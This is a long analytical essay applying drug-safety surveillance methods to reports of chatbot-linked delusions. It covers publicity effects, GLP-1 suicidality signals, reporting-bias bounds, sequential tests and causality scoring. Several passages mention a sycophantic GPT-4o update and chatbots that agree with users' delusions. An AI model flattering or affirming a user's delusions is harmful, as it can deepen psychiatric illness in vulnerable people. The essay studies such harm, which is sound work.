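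Many drugs do not show the Weber effect. Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues (2014), in *The Weber Effect*, tested 62 drugs approved between 2006 and 2010, and a summary in the journal Reactions Weekly was titled *Little evidence of Weber effect in US FAERS* (2014). *Diverging Safety Signals*, a study of three European treatments for spinal muscular atrophy, found the pattern in one of them. Matsuda and colleagues found that reports on three of five drugs in Japan peaked within six months of launch. Company representatives regularly visit hospitals to collect reports during those months, which may explain the peaks, but the study had no drug without such visits for comparison.

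An early peak in reports can also reflect a real peak in harm. The manufacturer of iguratimod had to follow every patient who took it, so the count of side effects did not depend on who chose to report them. *Effectiveness of drug safety measures* found that side effects were most common just after launch and fell after the company told doctors how to use the drug more safely.

ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and most of the published cases date from 2025, which is late for a Weber peak. But each major new version is also a kind of launch, and users pay most attention to a version when it is new. A small peak in reports after each release would therefore be weak evidence that new versions are more harmful than old ones.

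The ripple effect is a rise in reports on similar products after publicity about one of them. A story about delusions in ChatGPT users might prompt families of Gemini or Replika users to report delusions too. Those reports would be counted in the comparison row of ChatGPT's table, so ChatGPT's ROR would rise less than if the story had prompted reports only about ChatGPT. A comparison between chatbots and search engines would show the full increase. Researchers often list this effect as a limitation but seldom measure it.

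### Weight-loss drugs and suicidal thoughts

GLP-1 agonists lower blood sugar and reduce appetite. Doctors first prescribed them for type 2 diabetes, and two, semaglutide and liraglutide, later became popular for weight loss. In liraglutide's approval trials for weight loss, 9 of 3,384 patients on the drug reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 2 of 1,941 on placebo. If the drug had no effect, chance would produce a split at least that uneven towards liraglutide about 17% of the time. The American labels of the weight-loss versions nevertheless carried a warning about suicidal thoughts, because of experience with older weight-loss drugs.

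In 2023, Iceland's medicines agency received reports of suicidal thoughts and self-harm in people taking the two drugs, and in July the European Medicines Agency (EMA) opened a review. The FDA began its own investigation the same month, and the news spread quickly. KSL's *FDA requests removal of suicide warnings from weight-loss drug labels* cites a 2023 Reuters count of the FDA's database, which found 265 reports of suicidal thoughts or behaviour since 2010 for these and similar medicines.

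Schoretsanitis, Weiler and colleagues searched VigiBase up to 30 August 2023 for *Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality* (2024). They found 107 cases of suicidal or self-injurious reactions among 30,527 reports on semaglutide, and 162 among 52,131 on liraglutide. Suicidal thoughts were reported disproportionately often for semaglutide (reporting odds ratio 1.45) but not for liraglutide (1.04).

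*Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists and Suicidal Ideation* (Ruggiero, Mascolo and colleagues, 2024) used EudraVigilance and compared the GLP-1 drugs only with one another. Of 41,236 reports, 230 described suicidal events. The ROR for liraglutide was 3.98 against dulaglutide, a GLP-1 drug for diabetes, and semaglutide's reporting odds were about half of liraglutide's. Liraglutide therefore looked the worst of these drugs in EudraVigilance, although it had looked harmless in the other database.

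Two later analyses changed the comparison again. Scavone, Cerasuolo and colleagues calculated ratios from EudraVigilance reports for 2021 to 2025, but only for people who used the drugs to lose weight (*Reporting patterns of suicide- and self-injury-related events involving liraglutide, semaglutide, and tirzepatide*, 2026). Seijas-Amigo, Salgado-Barreira and colleagues compared weight-loss drugs with one another in the FDA's database (*Comparative pharmacovigilance analysis of suicidality-related adverse events*, 2026).

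| Data | Semaglutide compared with | ROR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Schoretsanitis and colleagues: suicidal thoughts, to August 2023 | All other drugs | 1.45 (1.18 to 1.77) |
| Same data | All other drugs, without reports naming an antidepressant | 1.28 (1.03 to 1.60) |
| Same data | All other drugs, only cases naming an antidepressant | 4.45 (2.52 to 7.86) |
| Same data | Metformin (diabetes) | 3.86 (2.91 to 5.12) |
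| Same data | Dapagliflozin (diabetes) | 5.56 (3.23 to 9.60) |
| Same data | Orlistat (weight loss) | 4.24 (2.69 to 6.69) |
| Ruggiero and colleagues: any suicidal event, to 10 July 2023 | Dulaglutide | 2.05 (1.40 to 3.01) |
| Same data | Liraglutide | 0.51 (0.38 to 0.69) |
| Scavone and colleagues: suicide or self-injury, 2021 to 2025 | Tirzepatide | 2.69 (1.91 to 3.83) |
| Seijas-Amigo and colleagues: suicidal thoughts, to February 2025 | Four other weight-loss drugs | 1.39 (0.99 to 1.94) |

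The ratio for one drug and much the same harm ranges from 0.51 to 5.56. The choice of harm affects the ratio just as much. *Association of Glucagon‐Like Peptide‐1 Receptor Agonists and Suicidality* (Au, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews an earlier analysis that gave semaglutide a reporting odds ratio (ROR) against metformin of 4.08 for suicidal thoughts and 0.0078 for completed suicide. Semaglutide is unlikely to quadruple the risk of suicidal thoughts relative to metformin while cutting the risk of completed suicide more than a hundredfold. The gap more likely arises because many metformin reports concern deliberate overdoses.

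When Schoretsanitis and colleagues excluded reports that listed an antidepressant, the ROR stayed just above 1, but the information component no longer gave a signal. They suggest that semaglutide may affect people with depression or anxiety more strongly, but such people are also more likely to have suicidal thoughts without the drug.

The FDA figures need careful interpretation. Seijas-Amigo and colleagues mention about 20,000 semaglutide reports in their text but used 7,728 to calculate the reporting odds ratio (ROR). With the larger number, the ROR would be about 0.54. They also found an ROR of 18.11 for liraglutide and completed suicide, based on 14 cases, and call that estimate fragile.

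Their data allow a rough check for the ripple effect. Tirzepatide, a newer drug of a similar kind, had 32 reports of suicidal thoughts out of about 23,000 reports in total, even though most of that total must have come after the publicity of 2023. If that publicity affected reporting on tirzepatide at all, it did not prompt many reports of suicidal thoughts.

Regulators based their decisions on other evidence. In April 2024, the EMA updated its conclusions and saw no need to change the product information. On 13 January 2026, the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour from Saxenda (liraglutide), Wegovy (semaglutide) and Zepbound (tirzepatide). It had pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients and found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour, or in anxiety, depression, irritability or psychosis. It had also compared intentional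 self-harm in 2.2 million people with diabetes starting either a GLP-1 drug or another type of diabetes drug, and again found no increase.

That is still the agency's position. The evidence supports it well for most patients, but less well for people with a serious psychiatric history, whom trials typically exclude. A study of medical records in Au and colleagues' review covers some of this group, patients who had already had suicidal thoughts. The thoughts recurred in 6.5% of those taking semaglutide and 14.1% of those taking other weight-loss drugs.

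Semaglutide and liraglutide already stood out in Ruggiero and colleagues' data, which ended on 10 July 2023, the day before the EMA's review began by their account. These dates do not support publicity as the cause of the signal. A more likely cause is a difference in who took the drugs. Of the 88 liraglutide reports, 60 named the weight-loss version, and people who are trying to lose weight differ from people who take dulaglutide for diabetes. Ruling out publicity therefore does not show that a signal reflects a harm.

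### Six checks for publicity

Cutroneo and colleagues advise analysts to rule out stimulated reporting before they trust a signal. Six checks can help, and each needs information that a chatbot reporting scheme would have to collect from the start.

Analysts can look for the effect of publicity by graphing cases twice, once by month of receipt and once by month of first symptoms. A news story in September can prompt reports that month of illnesses that began in April, which the second graph still counts in April. A peak that appears only in the graph of receipts therefore suggests publicity.

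Telling real increases from reports prompted by publicity requires accurate event dates, which are scarce. *Reverse translation of adverse event reports paves the way* found that event dates in the FDA's database spike on the first of each month, and more sharply on 1 January, probably because people who forget the exact day enter the first. Counts for the latest months are also low because some recent cases have not yet been reported. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* found that this delay is longer for side effects nobody has recognised yet. Publicity may also prompt people to report recent illnesses more than old ones, so even a graph of cases by the date symptoms began can show a false peak.

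An interrupted time series compares reports from before and after a news story. The analyst fits a trend to the months before the story, extends it, and measures how far the later months depart from it. Segec and colleagues used 12 months on each side. The analyst should choose the story in advance and repeat the calculation with random dates, as Hoffman and colleagues did. The method works poorly when coverage builds up gradually, and it cannot separate the effect of a story from that of a chatbot update in the same week.

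An increase in reports caused by growing use of a drug can also be mistaken for an effect of publicity. Gupta, Teasell and colleagues (2026), in *Alopecia Risk With GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists*, suspect that an FDA notice in 2023 raised reports of hair loss. Reports of general hair loss with semaglutide rose from 101 in 2023 to 218 in 2024. But many more people were taking the drug by then, and the yearly reporting odds ratio had already reached 1.43 in 2022, before the notice.

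**Analysts can restrict the analysis to reports received before the publicity.** This requires the date each report was received and the date of the first prominent story. If the signal remains, as it did with the GLP-1 drugs, publicity cannot be its only source. If it disappears, there may be too few early reports to detect it. In the invented table, 10 early reports of delusions would give a very wide interval whether or not the increase was real.

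**A harm left out of the news coverage can serve as a control.** If a newspaper covers delusions and reports of privacy breaches rise just as much, people are probably reporting more of everything. MacKrill and colleagues chose three control symptoms that nobody had mentioned on television.

| Symptom | Reports a month before any coverage | Reports a month after the broadcasts |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts (mentioned) | 0.4 | 24.0 |
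| Dizziness (control) | 0.2 | 7.0 |
| Irritability (control) | 0.2 | 4.75 |
| Drug withdrawal syndrome (control) | 0.4 | 4.25 |

Reports of suicidal thoughts rose most, but reports of the control side effects also rose many times over. Each report listed nearly three side effects on average, so someone reporting suicidal thoughts could have listed dizziness too. The starting numbers are also tiny, since 0.2 reports a month is one report every five months. For chatbots, it would help to count a control harm only when it is the main complaint in a report. Dependence would be a bad control for delusions, because a change in the chatbot could plausibly increase both.

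Separating reports by who sent them can help show whether publicity prompted them. Lawyers sent 12% of the hair-loss reports on liraglutide but 1.5% of those on semaglutide. In VigiBase, consumers sent 49% of the suicidality reports on semaglutide and 31% of those on liraglutide. A signal that comes entirely from lawyers' reports after a lawsuit deserves less trust than one that also appears in clinicians' reports, although news coverage may influence clinicians too. A lawyer's report may still be the best documented in the file, because the lawyer may have the full chat log and the hospital records.

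The most direct check is to ask people what prompted their report, which adds only one question to the form. People may not remember, or may prefer not to say that a law firm prompted them, so the analyst should also look for details taken from the news. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists publicised cases from 2025, including a man who came to believe in a "simulation". If accounts of that belief became common only after newspapers reported his story, the coverage probably influenced some of them.

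All six checks have trouble with true cases that are reported because of publicity. In France, reports of rhabdomyolysis more than doubled after a warning in 2001. *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles* notes that such increases may come from clinicians learning to recognise a side effect. Similarly, a mother might read a story about chatbot delusions, understand what happened to her son, and report it. Her report was prompted by publicity, but it may be accurate. If all 60 people in the invented table's prompted reports had been deluded, discarding those reports would be a mistake. It would also be a mistake to compare them with reports about other chatbots whose users had read no such story.

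The best way to separate real increases from reports prompted by publicity is to look for evidence that predates the publicity. A news story cannot have influenced a hospital record or chat log created before it appeared, even if it later prompted the family to report. Reviewers could therefore keep prompted reports that have such evidence and set aside those that rest on memory alone. This would exclude some true cases, and the well-documented cases that remain may be more severe than the rest. Medical records created after the publicity are less reliable for this purpose because publicity may also affect how often people seek care. After warnings about the effects of certain asthma drugs on mood, the monthly rate of adults' contacts with mental-health services rose from 8.32% to 8.93%.

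### The cluster of onsets in mid-2025

Morrin and colleagues analysed accounts from a support group, in which most of the 86 dated onsets fell between April and September 2025. The GPT-4o update, ChatGPT's new memory feature or growth in use could explain the cluster, but so could press coverage or the opening of the group's form on 7 August.

Opening the form could have produced the cluster by itself. Suppose, as an illustration, that 100 people fall ill every month. Each has a 1% chance of reporting in each of the six months after the month of onset, provided the form is open, which it is from August to January. Someone who fell ill in July has six chances to report, someone who fell ill in April has three, and someone who fell ill the previous December has none. The expected total is 36 reports, of which 27 (75%) have onsets between April and September. Real people don't stop reporting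 after exactly six months, but the median length of symptoms in the accounts was four months, so many of the episodes were recent.

| Explanation | Pattern it would produce | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | A rise among ChatGPT users soon after 24 April, then a fall | Exact onset dates, and the model version each person used |
| Memory across conversations | A lasting rise, mainly among people who had memory switched on | Account settings, and the date each person got the feature |
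| Growth in use | Onsets rising in step with each chatbot's use, with no later fall | Monthly users and hours of use for each chatbot |
| Press coverage | Bursts of accounts after major stories, whatever the date of onset | Date of receipt, and what prompted the account |
| Opening of the form | Onsets bunched around August 2025 for every chatbot | The same form over a later period |

The update is a weak explanation for the whole cluster, because OpenAI began withdrawing it within four days. Illness might take weeks to develop, so the update could explain some onsets in May or June, but not those in September. The memory feature fits a longer rise better, since it remained in place. Growth in use certainly explains some of the rise, as ChatGPT went from about 500 million weekly users in April to 800 million later in the year. Growth alone would not produce a fall after September, but reporting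 delays and the end of data collection in February 2026 would.

The effects of press coverage and of the form's opening are hard to separate because the two coincided. Robarts (2025), in *AI psychosis sees users 'co-creating delusions with technology'*, reported Morrin's warnings on 28 August, three weeks after the form went online. The GPT-4o story had broken in April, so every account came after some publicity. Nobody can date the onsets precisely either, because the form for relatives had only the question "When did this happen?" and a blank space for the answer. A mother might give the month her son first talked about a conscious AI or the month he went into hospital.

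Users of other chatbots could be a comparison group, since they received neither the GPT-4o update nor ChatGPT's memory. But if their accounts gave dates as often as ChatGPT users' accounts did, only about 27 of the 86 dated accounts would involve another chatbot or an unnamed one, which is too few to plot by month. If the support group kept the form open for another year and the peak moved later, the form would be the likely cause. If mid-2025 still stood out, something probably changed then.

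OpenAI's stored conversations could help more. The company could run one unchanged detector for delusional content over conversations from before, during and after April 2025, and divide the number flagged each week by the number of active users. Neither news coverage nor the support group's form affected which conversations OpenAI stored. A jump on 24 April that ended with the rollback would point to the update, while a rise that followed each person's access to memory would point to that feature. News coverage could still affect the result if it led people to talk to ChatGPT about AI psychosis, so reviewers would have to read a sample of the flagged conversations.

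## Working out how much reporting bias a signal can withstand

Checks for publicity cannot show that users of every chatbot are equally likely to report a harm, but analysts can calculate how unequal the reporting would have to be to explain a signal away. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) gives a method designed to find out whether one group of people, such as young men, suffers more harm than average from a single system, such as a vaccine or a lender's decisions.

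### From over-representation to relative risk

The method starts by comparing a group's share of users, Pr(G), with its share of reports, Pr(G | R). Pr(G) is the chance that a randomly chosen user belongs to group G, and Pr(G | R) is the chance that a randomly chosen report comes from that group. If young men make up 20% of users but send 35% of reports, they are over-represented among reports by a factor of 35 / 20 = 1.75.

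The report-to-incidence ratio is the number of reports divided by the number of people harmed. If R is a report and Y is a harm, the ratio is ρ = Pr(R) / Pr(Y) for all users and ρ_G = Pr(R | G) / Pr(Y | G) for the group G. Mistaken reports from unharmed people also raise the ratio.

By Bayes' rule, a group over-represented by 1.75 sends 1.75 times as many reports per user as the average. There are only two ways for that to happen: more of its members come to harm, or each harm produces more reports. In symbols,

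Pr(G | R) / Pr(G) = Pr(R | G) / Pr(R) = RR × (ρ_G / ρ)

where RR, the relative risk, is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. If the over-representation is at least β, and the group over-reports by a factor of at most b, then

RR ≥ β / b

In Dai and colleagues' example, the over-representation β is 1.75 and the over-reporting b is at most 1.25, so the relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, meaning the group experiences harm at least 40% more often than average. If b could be as high as 1.75, the bound would fall to 1, and over-reporting alone could explain the signal. In general, over-reporting can fully explain a signal only if b is at least as large as β.

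### True and false reports

A second result puts a lower limit on the share of the group that came to harm. Let t be the rate at which harmed members report and f the rate at which unharmed members report by mistake, both as multiples of the average reporting rate among all users. If t is larger than f, the share harmed is at least

(β − f) / (t − f)

With β = 1.5, f = 1 and t = 2, at least half the group has been harmed, which Dai and colleagues call extremely high for any application. But the same reports are also consistent with f = 1.4 and t = 101.4, which lower that minimum to 0.1%, and with f = 1.5, which lowers it to zero. A t of around 100 is realistic for a rare harm, because most users have nothing to report, so the average reporting rate is tiny.

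The reports alone are not enough to calculate t or f, because t also depends on how many harmed people did not report, and f on how many unharmed people did not report. Checking every report would identify the mistaken ones but would not show how many people in either group never reported.

### Checking a growing database every week

Safety staff usually test their data repeatedly as reports arrive. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* reviewed 18 vaccine-safety studies that did this, ten of which tested weekly. An ordinary test set to a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if the analyst looks once. Each further look is another chance for random variation in reports to cross the threshold, so raising the alarm at the first crossing produces too many false alarms. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated studies with no real effect and 100 looks at the data. The ordinary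 test gave a false alarm in 37.6% of them, compared with 2.2% for a test designed to be valid at any time.

Such a test can work like a series of bets. Suppose a chatbot has 60% of all users and is no more harmful than the rest, so that 60% of reports should name it. An analyst starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.2 for each report that names the chatbot, and multiplies it by 0.7 for each report that does not. The average multiplier is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 1, so the analyst cannot expect the stake to grow, whatever rule they use to decide when to stop. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The analyst can therefore check after every report and raise the alarm if the stake reaches 20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

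Statisticians call the stake an e-value. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) defines one as a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 when there is no effect. Dai and colleagues' version adjusts the size of the bets as reports come in and raises the threshold when there are several groups to test, so the threshold for seven groups would be 140 instead of 20.

*Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that sequential tests generally assume that data from earlier analyses stay the same. Reports on chatbots would change as staff removed duplicates and obtained chat logs, so a scheme might have to hold each report back until someone had checked it.

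Correcting for repeated looks does not remove bias, which is the larger problem. In *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2023), Schuemie, Bu and colleagues analysed American medical records on swine flu vaccination month by month. They tested 93 control outcomes, which the vaccine should not cause, such as a bruised toe. Comparison with the previous year's rates gave false alarms for 28.0% of them. Correcting for repeated looks reduced that to 18.3%, and also correcting for the bias visible in the other control outcomes reduced it to 5.4%. Their method typically needs 50 to 100 control outcomes, far more than the dozen or so harms that a chatbot scheme might record.

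### Results for vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues replayed the American reports of myocarditis after Covid-19 vaccination in the order they arrived. They compared each age and sex group's share of the reports with its estimated share of vaccinated people. With β set at 2 and a 10% false-alarm rate, the betting test identified men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. With β at 3, it identified the same groups on 5 April and 15 May.

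The test found the affected groups quickly, but the researchers already knew which harm to look for. They also chose β = 2 on the assumption that no group's rate of mistaken reports was more than twice the average reporting rate. Under that assumption, an alarm means only that the group's rate of myocarditis is above zero. Learning only that a group's rate of delusions is above zero would be of little use, since some users of any chatbot will develop them anyway.

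The mortgage test used real American loan applications from 2019, but the reports were simulated. The harm was being refused a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and there were 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. Because the loan data showed which applicants lenders refused, the researchers could calculate each group's true relative risk. The table gives averages for the betting test with β at 1.2.

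| Who reports | Largest over-reporting by any group | Reports before first alarm | True relative risk of first group identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly refused applicants with healthy finances | 1.4 | 638 | 1.70 |
| Everyone refused | 2.3 | 519 | 1.65 |
| Mostly refused applicants with poor finances | 2.7 | 403 | 1.65 |

In the last row, the formula guarantees a relative risk of only 1.2 / 2.7 = 0.44 because it covers the worst case, in which the group identified is also the one that over-reports most. The groups actually identified were at much higher risk than average. A faster test with a looser guarantee did worse, identifying groups with an average relative risk of only 1.05 when β was 1.6 and the reporting pattern was the same.

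Stronger claims also require many more reports. Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 increased the number of reports the betting test required from 638 to about 16,400 when applicants with healthy finances reported most.

### ChatGPT's share of reports and of users

Dai and colleagues compare groups of people who use the same system. Treating each chatbot's users as a group among all chatbot users extends their model in a way they did not test. The algebra still holds, and the model allows people to belong to several groups, as people who use several chatbots would. But a relative risk above 1 could reflect who uses a chatbot rather than what it does to them.

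Morrin and colleagues analysed 185 support-group accounts, of which 126 (68.1%) named ChatGPT. That is more than expected only if ChatGPT's share of chatbot users is below 68.1%.

| Assumed share of users | Over-representation | How much more readily ChatGPT cases would have to produce reports than other cases to explain it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.36 | 2.1 times |
| 60% | 1.14 | 1.4 times |
| 70% | 0.97 | No excess to explain |

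The last column is needed because b compares ChatGPT's users with an average that includes them. At a 50% share, over-reporting of 36% relative to that average means that ChatGPT cases are reported about twice as readily as other cases. At a 60% share, reporting ChatGPT cases 1.4 times as readily as others is enough to produce the signal, and ChatGPT's prominence in the news could easily cause a difference of that size.

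The assumed share also matters more than the statistical test. With the bets described above and these 185 accounts, the final stake would be about 7 at a 60% share, short of 20, and about 69,000 at a 50% share, where the multipliers are 1.25 and 0.75.

Published estimates of ChatGPT's share differ because they measure different things. *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) cites the data firm Apptopia's figures for the app market, 69.1% in January 2025 and 45.3% a year later. For web traffic, The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping* (2026) gives 75.7% in February 2025 and 61.7% in February 2026. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) counts unique users across apps and the web, which is closest to the share used in the model. On that measure, ChatGPT first fell below 50% in March 2026, after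 the last of the 185 accounts had arrived. Most of the dated harms began in the middle of 2025, so a share between 55% and 70% is a reasonable guess. That puts the over-representation factor between 1.24 and 0.97, meaning ChatGPT is over-represented slightly or not at all.

The excess also depends on who wrote the account. ChatGPT appears in 57.9% of users' own accounts and 78.9% of those from relatives and others. At a 60% share, it is slightly under-represented in users' own accounts (0.96) and over-represented in the rest (1.31). Some relatives may have named the only chatbot they had heard of.

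Surveys of users can give an even wider range. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that 44% used ChatGPT (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). In the same survey, 49% used any chatbot (Pew Research Center, chart in *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*, 2026). About 90% of chatbot users therefore use ChatGPT, which would make it under-represented in the accounts, with a ratio of 0.76.

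But many of those people use other chatbots too. The figures for seven products in Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) add up to 116% of adults, or more than two chatbots per user. ChatGPT makes up 38% of that total but 77% of the mentions of the main chatbots in the support-group accounts (126 of 164), so it is over-represented by a factor of 2.0. The accounts mostly name one chatbot each, while the survey counts every chatbot a person ever uses, so neither figure is a fair comparison. A better survey would ask which chatbot people use most.

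Hours of use matter as well. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) puts average use at about 215 minutes a month for ChatGPT, 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. If risk grows with time spent, ChatGPT would produce more cases per user than the others even if its risk per hour were no higher.

### Estimating over-reporting

A survey could ask people who had a harmful episode which chatbot they used and whether they reported it, but these people are hard to find. If one user in 1,000 comes to harm and 1% of those report it, a survey of 100,000 users would reach about 100 harmed people, of whom about one would have reported it. Some of the 100 would also not recognize that anything was wrong.

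Capture-recapture estimates the total number of cases from the overlap between two lists. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and seeing what share of a second catch has marks. If the two lists contain n₁ and n₂ cases, and m cases appear on both, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m. The following numbers are invented.

| | Support group | Hospitals | On both lists | Estimated total |
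|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 140 | 90 | 21 | 600 |
| Other chatbots | 60 | 60 | 9 | 400 |
| All | 200 | 150 | 30 | 1,000 |

The support group heard about 140 of A's estimated 600 cases (23.3%) and 200 of all 1,000 cases (20%), so b is 23.3 / 20 = 1.17. If A has half of all users, its 70% share of the group's reports is 1.4 times its share of users, and its relative risk is 1.4 / 1.17 = 1.2.

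This calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one does not change a person's chance of being on the other. If hospital doctors refer families to the support group, the overlap grows and the estimated total is too low. If families contact the group because no hospital would admit their relative, the overlap shrinks and the total is too high. An error that affects every chatbot equally would largely cancel out of b. But doctors who had read only about ChatGPT might refer only the families of ChatGPT users, which would make the total too low for ChatGPT alone.

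Small overlaps also make the estimate very uncertain. In the invented example, A's cases reach the support group 1.6 times as readily as other cases, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 3.2.

The support group would also have to match the lists itself, with the families' consent, because the researchers received the 185 accounts without names. News stories would be a poor second list, because families who contact a support group may also be easier for journalists to find.

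Medical records can give an estimate of b without a total. Researchers would identify patients whose notes describe a chatbot-related episode and find out how many had reported it. In the table, 21 of 90 had done so for chatbot A and 9 of 60 for the others. The estimate applies to people ill enough to see a doctor, and only 55 of the 185 accounts mentioned a health professional. The records may also have the same bias as the reports, if doctors write down "ChatGPT" more often than the name of a companion app they don't know.

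## Judging whether a chatbot contributed to a single case

Even a complete and unbiased set of reports would not show whether the chatbot affected the person in any one of them. For individual cases, drug-safety staff use causality assessment, a structured judgement of how likely a product is to have contributed to one person's harm. *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2008 review that counted 34 assessment methods. Two frequently used ones are the Naranjo questionnaire and the WHO-UMC system.

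### Ten questions or one overall judgement

Naranjo and coworkers at the University of Toronto published their questionnaire in 1981 for trials of new drugs, and doctors now use it much more widely. A rater answers ten questions with "yes", "no" or "don't know" and adds up the points. Under the scoring rules in LiverTox, an American government reference work on liver damage from drugs, totals can run from −4 to 13. A total of 0 or less makes the link between drug and reaction "doubtful", 1 to 4 "possible", 5 to 8 "probable", and 9 or more "definite".

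| Question | Yes | No | Use for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | Carries over |
| 2. Did the event appear after the person took the drug? | +2 | −1 | Carries over, if someone can date the start of the relevant use |
| 3. Did it improve when the person stopped, or took a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 | Carries over, but other treatment usually starts at the same time |
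| 4. Did it return when the person started again? | +2 | −1 | Carries over, if the version and amount of use are similar |
| 5. Could other causes alone have produced it? | −1 | +2 | Carries over |
| 6. Did it return on a placebo? | −1 | +1 | Loses its meaning |
| 7. Did blood tests show a toxic level? | +1 | 0 | Loses its meaning |
| 8. Did severity rise or fall with the dose? | +1 | 0 | Hours of use are a rough substitute |
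| 9. Did the person react similarly to the same or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | Carries over to earlier chatbots |
| 10. Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | A clinician's examination counts |

"Don't know" scores 0 on every question.

Raters using the WHO-UMC system, named after the WHO and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, choose directly among six grades instead of adding up points. Two of the grades are for cases with too little information. A "certain" link requires plausible timing, no other illness or drug that could explain the symptoms, a plausible response to stopping the drug and, if necessary, a return of symptoms on restarting it. A "probable" link needs no restart, and other explanations need only be unlikely. A case is "possible" if the timing is reasonable but an illness or another drug could also explain it. It is "unlikely" if the timing makes a link improbable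 and other explanations are plausible. The guidance is deliberately loose, so the result depends on the rater's overall judgement.

### How well raters agree

Three of the Naranjo questionnaire's developers agreed well when they rated 63 cases, with kappas from 0.64 to 0.71. Later users have agreed less. *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment* (Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues, 2011) reports that seven investigators rated suspected drug reactions in children admitted to hospital, with a kappa of 0.45 for the first 40 cases and 0.44 for another 40. Kappas for pairs of raters ranged from 0.27 to 0.86 in the first set. LiverTox cites a Spanish study of 225 suspected liver injuries in which two reviewers agreed on 45% of cases, with a kappa of 0.17.

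The questions cause some of the trouble. The Liverpool investigators had to answer "don't know" so often that only 8 of their first 280 ratings were "definite", although they had unanimously judged several cases to be definite. Gallagher and colleagues also point out that nobody has justified the points or the cut-offs.

They built a flowchart to replace the questionnaire and reached a kappa of 0.60 with it on the second 40 cases. With four raters in Cape Town, Mouton and colleagues found a kappa of only 0.27 for the flowchart on 48 cases, compared with 0.61 for the WHO-UMC system, the least structured of the three methods. The Cape Town raters all worked in one department and had long experience of drug safety, so shared habits may explain part of their agreement. Mouton and colleagues also reported that the flowchart gave no instructions for cases in which several drugs might have acted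 together. Varallo, Planeta and colleagues (2017), in *Imputation of adverse drug reactions*, add that the verdict on a case varies with the method.

No reliability study limited to psychiatric reactions appears to exist. Reliability is probably worse for these reactions than for others, because no blood test or scan can confirm a delusion and most psychiatric symptoms have many possible causes. *Molecular, Pathophysiological, and Clinical Aspects of Corticosteroid-Induced Neuropsychiatric Effects* reports that even psychiatric reactions to steroids lack a specific diagnostic tool, and that researchers have used up to 39 scales to describe them.

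In a recent case, one answer made the difference between a "possible" and a "probable" drug reaction. Hariri (2026), in *Cycloserine-Induced Psychosis in a Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis Patient in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia*, describes a soldier who became psychotic about three and a half months into treatment with several drugs, including cycloserine, a recognised cause of psychosis. The scores in Hariri's table add up to 4, or "possible", because other drugs in the regimen could have been responsible. Hariri notes that ruling them out would have raised the score to 7, or "probable". The abstract gives the score as 5 and still calls it "possible", although 5 falls in the "probable" range.

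The soldier's symptom score fell from 52 to 25 within two days of stopping cycloserine, which added a point for improvement. But his doctors had doubled his evening dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, a week before the second measurement. LiverTox's rules give no point for improvement that comes from treating the illness, so another rater could reasonably have scored the case 3.

### Adapting the questions to chatbots

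Judging timing requires deciding when exposure began. A man who becomes manic after using a chatbot at work for three years scores two points on question 2 because he fell ill after exposure, and he would score the same if he had fallen ill on his second day. For a chatbot, it makes more sense to count from the first conversation about the subject of the delusion, or from a sharp rise in use.

Dechallenge, the response when use stops, is harder to interpret for chatbots than for most drugs. A person with delusions rarely decides to give up a chatbot that agrees with them. Use usually stops when relatives take the phone away or a hospital admits the person, and admission also brings antipsychotics, regular sleep and an end to cannabis or stimulants. If the delusions fade over the next two weeks, any of these changes could be responsible. If they persist, the chatbot could still have contributed,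 because a delusion may outlast whatever started it. Gallagher and colleagues changed the equivalent question for drugs partly because some reactions leave lasting damage.

Cleaner evidence would come from someone who stopped using a chatbot while living at home, with no change in their medication, sleep or drug use. A company can also end users' exposure without anyone going into hospital, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Dated records of users' symptoms from the weeks before and after that change would be useful, even though the update was available for only days.

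Deliberate rechallenge would be unethical, since a doctor would have to give a recently deluded patient the chatbot back to see whether the delusions returned. But patients sometimes resume using it on their own. For a restart to count as a "yes" under LiverTox's rules, the person must resume a similar dose by the same route, which for a chatbot would mean a similar version, similar hours of use and similar topics. The rules also allow a "yes" without a restart if the link is already well known and a restart would be unethical. Raters should not use that exception for chatbots, because they are still trying to establish the link.

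Question 5, on other causes, needs the most change. Gallagher and colleagues found it hard to answer "no" even for ordinary drug reactions, so they replaced the question with one about how likely another cause is, with "unsure" as an option. Psychosis can begin in a young adult with no obvious trigger, so ruling out other causes is hard here too.

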